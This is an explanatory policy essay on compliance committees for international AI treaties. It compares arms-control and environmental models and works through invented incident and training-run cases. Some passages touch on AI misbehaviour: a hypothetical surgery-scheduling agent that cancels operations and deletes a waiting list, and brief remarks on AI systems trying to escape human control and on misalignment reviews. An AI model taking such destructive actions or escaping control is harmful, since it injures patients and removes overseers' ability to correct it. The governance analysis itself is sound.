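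The drafters took this procedure largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that they cut the convention's time limit for replies from ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and that even five may be too long. The draft also requires a vote to start an inspection, whereas under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless a vote stops it.

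The Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto, so none of them could block an investigation alone, the way Russia did over Syria in 2017. There is good reason to doubt that the five would accept the draft, since a majority could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. The Montreal rules would bar a Council member from voting on its own case, but Articles III and XI do not.

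If the Council finds a Party in breach, it can require more monitoring, make the Party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. A Party with credible evidence can act without the Council's prior approval, but it should use force only as a last resort and, except in an emergency, try other measures first. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a Party that went too far.

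The draft justifies these strikes under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it lets a state strike first. A government might arguably consent to such strikes by joining the treaty, but the draft also allows them against states that have not joined and so have not consented.

Article XV makes it difficult for a Party to avoid the consequences of non-compliance by withdrawing, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. A withdrawing Party must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

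The draft offers governments little help in return for these obligations. Parties may make voluntary contributions to train officials and build expertise in other countries, but a Party accused of a breach has no special claim to that money. The closed technical sessions most resemble a facilitative procedure, but the Council that holds them can also recommend an attack, so a government would have good reason to be careful about what it admitted there.

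### Other proposals

Arms control has been the usual model for drafts that limit AI training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same main limit as the book's draft, 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train.

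The book and the proposal by Scher and colleagues both come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the proposal would start with an Executive Council of only two members, the United States and China. These countries lead in AI, and having only two members would make the agreement quicker to change. However, in most serious cases the two members would be the accuser and the accused, and neither could outvote the other. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention reached no conclusion about Cuba's accusation for a similar reason. The proposal partly addresses this problem by supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other, so that neither has to rely on a joint verdict.

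*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a milder, "conditional" treaty. It would require audits of models above a computing threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risk was unacceptable. A pause would deal directly with the dangerous model, without anyone having to prove bad faith. But a government could ignore the pause, so the treaty would still need a way to respond to a government that did.

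The proposal closest to environmental law is José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, which considers a framework convention on AI. States would agree on a broad treaty first and add detailed protocols later, as they did for ozone and climate change. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid, in which the first treaty would also include some specific obligations and ways to implement them on issues where governments already agree. Experience with the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions suggests that a compliance committee should be among those early provisions.

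In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi suggest that states use AI agents designed to refuse actions that would violate a chosen treaty. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This design could reduce accidental breaches, but a government could still use a different agent or secretly alter the approved one, so other governments would need a way to detect this.

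The table compares the Council of Europe's convention with the two proposals for banning superintelligence.

| | Council of Europe convention | Book's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Party's report, or a dispute between Parties | Another Party's complaint, monitoring, a whistleblower or the Party's own report | Monitoring, intelligence, inspections or a whistleblower |
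| Who decides | Conference of the Parties, which can only recommend | Executive Council of 15 | Executive Council, initially the United States and China |
| Help | Advice and cooperation | Voluntary funding for training and expertise | Security and access to AI infrastructure, mainly as reasons to join |
| Harshest response | Non-binding recommendation | Military action | Disrupting the development of superintelligence |
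| Protection of secrets | Exempts defence and lets Parties exempt national security | Inspectors pass on only what is relevant to the treaty | Accepts some risk of leaks as a cost of verification |

The convention has a Conference and periodic reports like those of an environmental treaty, but no compliance committee. The book's draft provides for inspectors and short deadlines, but no separate body where a government could discuss a problem before the Council considers it. Neither text offers a government that is struggling to comply both an action plan and money, as the Montreal Protocol can.

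### Talks between governments

The United States and China, whose agreement matters most for limits on frontier AI, are still deciding how to discuss those limits. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a July 2026 briefing for a policy dialogue, described the two countries as moving further apart.

By late September, the United States and China had held a dialogue on AI, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it their first AI dialogue, although officials from the two countries had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

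After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments planned to discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about it, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared danger but expected competition to get in the way.

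The United States and China could use the new channel to ask each other the kind of question a clarification request contains. But a clarification request has to refer to a rule, and the reported terms of their agreement commit them to talk without setting a limit on AI that either could accuse the other of breaking.

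## Could a facilitative committee handle AI obligations that touch national security?

A facilitative committee could handle some AI obligations well, even between rivals, but it would be close to useless for security-sensitive ones. These are obligations that outsiders can check only with information a state guards for military or intelligence reasons. A government can show anyone its AI statute, but it will hesitate to list the chips in a data centre that its intelligence agency uses.

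Experience with environmental and arms control treaties suggests five tests for sorting these duties. No treaty uses these tests. Both the tests and the verdicts below are inferences from past cases, and someone who weighs those cases differently could reasonably reach a different verdict on some duties.

### Five tests

One test of whether a facilitative committee would suit these obligations is whether states fail to comply because they can't or because they choose not to. Saint Vincent struggled to control its HFC imports and, once it had help, wrote a plan with a faster schedule. Canada understood its Kyoto target but chose to leave the protocol.

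Another question is whether a state can still undo the harm after months of talks. Liechtenstein retired its emission units two years late, but the delay added nothing to the atmosphere. Belarus, by contrast, dissolved the group Ecohome while its cases were still open before the Aarhus committee.

The government must also be able to show the facts without giving away secrets. Israel could explain its excess HCFCs with national totals, whereas Somalia needed records that its intelligence agency held.

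A committee has more influence if the treaty provides something the other Parties can withhold. Bulgaria fixed its emissions reporting within seven months of losing the right to sell surplus emissions units. Belarus withdrew from the Aarhus Convention after losing little except seats and offices under it.

Finally, peer pressure works only if there are enough other parties to apply it. Belarus and its allies were outvoted 37 to 4 at the Aarhus meeting, but Cuba's accusation against the United States led nowhere because both governments had to agree to any conclusion.

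Some of these tests matter more than others. Negotiators can create a benefit to withhold, as the Basel Parties did when they set up a fund, but they cannot slow the harm from a breach. If states are likely to break a duty on purpose, and a breach does lasting damage within days, a facilitative committee is unsuited to handling that duty, regardless of the other tests.

| Duty | Do failures come from lack of capacity? | Can a state undo the harm? | Can it show the facts without secrets? | Is there something to withhold? | Are there enough Parties? | Verdict |
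|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a law and name a contact point | Usually | Yes | Yes | Money, if there is a fund | Yes | Good fit |
| Report serious AI incidents | Often | Partly | Mostly | Money and technical analysis | Yes | Good for late reports, poor for hidden incidents |
| Declare large data centres and training runs | Sometimes | Errors yes, secret runs no | At civilian sites, mostly | Chips | Few that matter | Good for errors, poor for concealment |
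| Admit inspectors | Rarely | No | In part | Chips | Few that matter | Poor, except for preparing visits |
| Stay under a training limit or pause | Rarely | No | With difficulty | Chips, but not from states that make their own | Very few | Unsuitable, except for accidents a state reports itself |

### Laws and contact points

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It would have each Party set up or empower an agency to deal with researchers whose work comes close to the banned areas. The agency would penalise those who did banned research and run a secure system for reporting accidental dangerous discoveries. A country without an AI regulator may have nobody who can draft such rules. The committee could send it a model law, help it apply for money and agree a timetable, much as Basel's committee has done for waste. A statute is public, and a year's delay in a country with little AI development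 usually does limited damage.

A facilitative committee is a worse fit for the countries whose laws matter most. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlines a possible US law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. If a treaty required such a law and Congress refused to pass it, the cause would be a political choice, which an offer of training would not address.

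The committee could still record that a government had not passed a required law. It would also need authority to review the content of the laws that governments do pass. Under a rule like the Paris committee's, which bars it from reviewing content, a one-page AI statute with no penalties would count as full compliance.

### Incident reports

The committee would probably deal most often with late incident reports. A government would usually learn about an incident from the company, bank or hospital where it happened, and the report can be delayed at any office between there and the foreign ministry. Staff, training and a clear reporting rule can fix most of these delays.

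The warning itself should not go through the committee, because other users of the same AI system may need it within hours. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. A similar hotline could carry the warning, and the committee could later ask about any delay. If one office did both jobs, a government might hold back a warning while its lawyers worked out what it would be admitting.

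Incidents the committee never hears about are harder to deal with, because silence can also mean that nothing happened, as with Basel's notices of import bans. An AI treaty could require governments to submit a short statement every three months, even if only to say that they know of no serious incident. A missing statement would then automatically open a case, and a false statement would be a separate breach, more serious than a late report.

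Most incident reports could leave out the dangerous details. Other governments need to know what the system did, how much damage followed and whether their own users are at risk, but not the exact weakness that let it happen. With a military accident, however, a rival may learn something useful from the admission alone. Negotiators could exempt such accidents openly, as the Council of Europe's convention exempts defence. That would leave a large gap in reporting, but without the exemption governments would probably file false statements.

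The treaty should not cut a country off from safety warnings, because that would put its neighbours at risk too. It makes more sense to withhold money, or the detailed technical studies that other Parties share after an incident.

### Data centres and training runs

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would require each Party to register every group of AI chips above the size limit within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, listing locations, quantities, serial numbers and the links between chips. Each Party would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. A careful government could easily make a mistake, such as leaving out a pallet of broken chips. The mistake would resemble Zambia's double counting of refrigerants, and a few letters could fix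 it.

The rules on training runs would also cause honest disputes. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed treaty thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs, so the thresholds would have to change, and one suggestion is to revise them every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or later training as well. If a treaty sets a single limit of 10²⁴ without settling this, a developer that uses 8 × 10²³ operations at first and 3 × 10²³ afterwards is under the limit when only initial training counts, but 10 per cent over it when both count. A facilitative committee is well suited to resolving such questions before anyone alleges cheating.

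Secrecy is less of an obstacle to finding data centres than to checking what they do. Governments can detect and count computing hardware more easily than code because it is physical and comes through a concentrated supply chain. But they can learn little about the purpose of a data centre's work by measuring its power and heat. The book's draft includes rerunning declared tasks at the agency's own facility, which requires handing over code and data. The draft would adapt its methods to each site's national security sensitivity. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off, and few defence ministries would agree to that.

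Access to chips is the most obvious benefit to withhold from a country that breaks the treaty. The book's draft would normally allow chip sales between Parties and refuse them to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. That would give the committee influence over a country that imports its chips, but much less over the United States or China. The United States hardly depends on other countries for chip designs. Amodei wants it to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, in which case China would get few American chips by joining and so would have few to lose by breaking the treaty.

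The committee should therefore handle missing entries, counting errors and unclear definitions. If another Party has credible evidence that a government hid a site or a run, the committee should stop handling the case.

### Inspectors

A government may have ordinary difficulties with a routine inspection, such as visa delays or a data centre with no officials trained to escort foreign visitors. The committee could help in advance by agreeing with each country which entrances inspectors will use, what equipment they may bring and which rooms need managed access.

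Refusing an approved inspection is almost always deliberate. The book's draft allows the host 24 hours, during which officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Three weeks of friendly correspondence would defeat the inspection's purpose, because an operator can delete training records much faster than a factory can remove its machinery. A refusal is easy to prove without secret information, which is one reason to attach a consequence to it directly.

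The draft makes some concessions that might encourage governments to agree. Both the inspected Party and the Party requesting the inspection must approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Executive Council changes the limit. Approving the names in advance would be important, because a suspected Party that first sees the list on the day of the inspection can object to everyone on it.

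### Training limits and pauses

A state could exceed a training limit by accident, for example if a company miscounts or deceives its regulator. Once the government had stopped and reported the run, as the book's draft requires, a committee could help it improve its supervision. It would be sensible to treat the case as an accident only if the government came forward before anyone accused it. Otherwise a state that cheated deliberately could wait until a rival noticed, then report itself and claim it was an accident.

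Most serious breaches would be deliberate. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, the lead could change hands while the agreement is still needed. That would give each side a strong reason to cheat, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect only a penalty as large as the potential gain to outweigh it.

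Anthropic offers a mild example of the same pressure. Amodei has recommended that a new frontier model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build its successors, but the company adopted a wait of only 14 days, which he says it may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had the capacity to wait longer, and its chief executive favours the stricter rule, but it chose a looser one while its competitors were free to do as they liked. Governments that distrust each other would have stronger reasons to do the same.

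### Would a committee be fast enough?

The table compares Kyoto's time limits with some clocks from AI.

| What takes the time | Days |
|---|---|
| Kyoto's ordinary procedure (35 weeks) | 245 |
| Kyoto's expedited procedure (14 weeks) | 98 |
| Wait that Amodei recommends before a new frontier model helps build its successors | 60–90 |
| Wait that Anthropic adopted | 14 |
| Explanation of a suspected breach under the book's draft treaty | 5 |
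| 10²⁴ operations on 10,000 H100 chips at half speed | 2.3 |

The last row follows from the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second for one H100. At half speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 56 hours.

Even Kyoto's expedited procedure would finish eight days after the longest wait Amodei recommends. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the new model could be helping to build the next one before a Kyoto branch had finished screening the question. Amodei's proposal concerns US companies, not treaty members, so the comparison shows only how fast the technology might move while a committee deliberates. It may also understate the problem, because The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate,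 35 weeks would bring nearly as much progress as 70 weeks without it.

A faster committee would only partly solve the problem. A two-day training run will be over before any government can answer a letter, so stopping it requires continuous monitoring of the chips. A procedure that starts with a complaint can at best limit what happens to the finished model.

For some duties, negotiators could make delay hurt the government that causes it instead of helping it. If a treaty adopted a waiting period, it could extend the period while a question about the model is open, so that a government that answered slowly would hold up its own company. The government would need protection against rivals who filed questions just to prolong the wait, perhaps a rule that each extension lasts ten days and needs a vote.

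### A report two months late

Belmora is an invented country with one official in charge of AI policy. On 1 March, an AI agent that schedules surgery for a group of hospitals cancels several hundred operations and deletes the waiting list. The treaty gives Belmora 14 days to report a serious incident, so the report is due on 15 March. It arrives on 14 May, 60 days late.

The secretariat compares the two dates and opens a case the same day, without anyone having to accuse Belmora. It immediately sends the technical part of the report to other countries, in case their hospitals use the same agent, and gives Belmora ten days to explain the delay.

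Belmora answers on 22 May that the hospitals told the health ministry on 3 March, but the only official there who knew about the treaty was on leave until late April. The committee asks for the 3 March message and the official's leave record, because a government that had held back the report until after an election could also blame a staff shortage.

Two committee members and someone from the treaty's fund hold a video call with Belmora on 28 May. They agree on an action plan: hospitals and other essential services will report to a single address within three days, and the fund will pay to train two more officials for the job. In September the secretariat will run a drill with an invented incident.

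On 4 June, 21 days after the case opened, the committee publishes its finding that the report was late and states that it saw no sign of concealment. The published finding names Belmora, gives the dates and summarises the plan, but leaves out how the agent gained permission to delete the list. If Belmora is late again within two years, the Parties can suspend its access to the shared technical studies, but not to warnings.

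This case passes nearly all the tests, but the procedure could not undo the two months in which other hospitals went without a warning. The hotline would have helped only if someone in Belmora had known to use it.

### A suspected training run

Karsia, also invented, is a major AI power with 10,000 H100 chips at a registered site. It has declared that the site only runs finished models for customers, but a company there begins training a new model that will use 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the treaty's limit. Suppose the treaty has the deadlines in the book's draft but no continuous monitoring of chips, and sends every complaint to a facilitative committee first.

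| Day | Training run | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts | No other government knows |
| 3 | Already past the limit | A rival notices unusual power use and sends a notice |
| 4 | Continues | Karsia acknowledges the notice |
| 7 | Finishes | The committee is waiting for an explanation |
| 8 | Company copies the model elsewhere | Karsia blames a surge in customer demand |
| 9 | Company starts to use the model | The committee must decide what to do |

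On day 9, the committee has Karsia's explanation and the rival's suspicion, either of which could be wrong. The rival has an informant inside the company but will not reveal this to a committee that may include Karsia's allies. The usual facilitative measures would not help here. Karsia does not need money or training, and if the committee offers a dialogue, Karsia will accept but delay it by asking for a first meeting in three weeks.

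The committee can still help by asking Karsia for the site's activity logs within 24 hours. If Karsia produces them and they show thousands of small customer tasks, the matter may end there. If it refuses, the case should go to the treaty's political body on day 10 without a finding of guilt. That body can vote for an inspection, which under the draft's rule would put inspectors inside the site by day 11 or 12.

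Inspectors would be looking for a training run that ended days earlier. They might find the model, the logs, or evidence that someone had deleted them. If they found only a clerical error in the declaration, the political body could return the case to the committee. If they found a breach, the Parties would have to decide what to do about a model that already existed in several places, and no action plan could reverse that.

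### Designing the committee

These cases suggest using two separate tracks. One would handle late, missing or mistaken filings and could offer help. The other would handle allegations of concealment, refusals to admit inspectors, and governments that ignore two deadlines in a row. The treaty should specify which facts put a case on each track, instead of leaving transfers to the committee's judgement as Kyoto did. No existing draft combines these features, so the design as a whole is a proposal.

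If a state fails to submit a required document, the facilitative process should start automatically, as it does under the Paris Agreement. A state that doesn't respond to the committee should also face a consequence, as states did under the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch.

A committee that meets a few times a year cannot handle deadlines of a few days. An AI committee with such deadlines would need a few paid members on call and a secretariat with a duty officer, so that someone is available every day. This would cost more than most environmental committees have ever had to spend. If governments want quick answers but leave the funding voluntary, the committee will end up with a backlog like that of the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee.

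For secret material, the committee could appoint a panel of about five people with security clearance. Agreeing on whose clearance counts would be hard, since governments rarely trust each other's vetting. The Parties could keep a list of candidates and let each country strike off a fixed number of names once a year, before any case arose that it might want to obstruct. No panel member should come from the country making the accusation or the one accused. The panel would also need stricter rules for handling information than environmental committees have, probably closer to those of the OPCW.

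The panel could then publish its conclusions without the evidence. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows how this can work inside a company. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

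Two other reviews that METR published that autumn had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their review, though it made no redactions. For the other, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. This second review agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. So outsiders can publish a partly unwelcome conclusion while much of the evidence stays private.

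Like METR, a treaty panel should have the right to comment on redactions, so that readers who cannot see the evidence can at least learn how much is missing. The comparison is limited, though, because Anthropic invited its evaluators, while a state under suspicion should not get to choose its own. A company also has less to hide than an army, yet Anthropic still kept the right to redact details of its models' design.

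In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI researcher Ajeya Cotra makes the more basic objection that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or reject. If a panel declared a country's model safe but kept its reasons secret, other governments would have little cause to believe it.

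The objection has less force if the panel answers narrower questions. Experts from rival countries could agree on whether a site has more chips than its owner declared, or whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, because these questions have right answers. The question of whether a model is dangerous often has no such answer. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The panel should leave judgements about whether a model is dangerous to scientists who can publish their evidence.

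A case of suspected cheating should move to the political body on a fixed date unless the committee votes by a large majority to keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar default for challenge inspections. If a large majority were needed to refer a case instead, a couple of sympathetic members could keep it in the facilitative process until it no longer mattered.

### Is such a committee worth having?

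The best argument for a facilitative committee is that it encourages participation. A government unsure whether it can meet its duties is more likely to join if its first mistake leads to a phone call instead of sanctions. Broad membership matters for AI because a company could move its training to a country outside the treaty, and a chip register with many gaps would be easy to evade. The Minamata Convention's mild committee did not deter China or Iran, both of which rejected the Rotterdam Convention's committee.

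Governments can attract more members to a treaty by leaving out every difficult obligation, but a treaty with 150 members and no limit on AI training might be worth less than one that limits training and binds only the United States and China. Negotiators could assign the training limit to a body with inspectors and have the facilitative committee handle every member's obligations on laws, incidents and declarations. Some governments would still refuse to join because of the inspection body, so the committee can preserve only part of the gain in membership.

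Supporters of a facilitative committee also expect governments to be more candid with it. Many serious AI accidents might begin as small incidents that somebody was embarrassed to report, and a government that fears punishment will be tempted to call a serious incident minor. The record of environmental treaties gives this argument only modest support, since governments rarely reported themselves unless they got something in return. An AI committee would probably need to promise help and adopt a rule that a promptly reported accident cannot by itself lead to a penalty.

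The argument for a facilitative committee is most solid for weaker states. AI systems made in a few countries are used almost everywhere, so an incident may first appear in a country with no regulator and no specialist who can recognise it. A committee with a modest fund could help such a country recognise incidents and warn everyone else, and security secrets would not prevent this.

But the states that matter most are few and powerful. Peer pressure from a hundred governments may have little effect if the United States or China thinks its security is at stake, and neither needs the committee's money. Most of the committee's cases would concern countries that lack the means to build a dangerous model. That might be acceptable for a body with a limited job, but governments could cite the growing number of closed cases as proof that the treaty was working even if the hardest case never reached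 the committee, as happened under Kyoto. To report honestly, the committee would count closed paperwork cases separately from open questions about training limits in its annual report.

A cheat could also use the committee to gain time. Fixed deadlines and automatic transfer would reduce the danger, but the political body that receives the case may be just as slow. If that body needs the consent of both the accuser and the accused, it will probably fail to reach agreement, as the consultative meetings on biological weapons did. If it votes by majority, the most powerful states may never join. Improving the committee would not remove this problem, so the negotiators would have to choose between consent and majority voting before they decided where to send the cases that the committee gives up.
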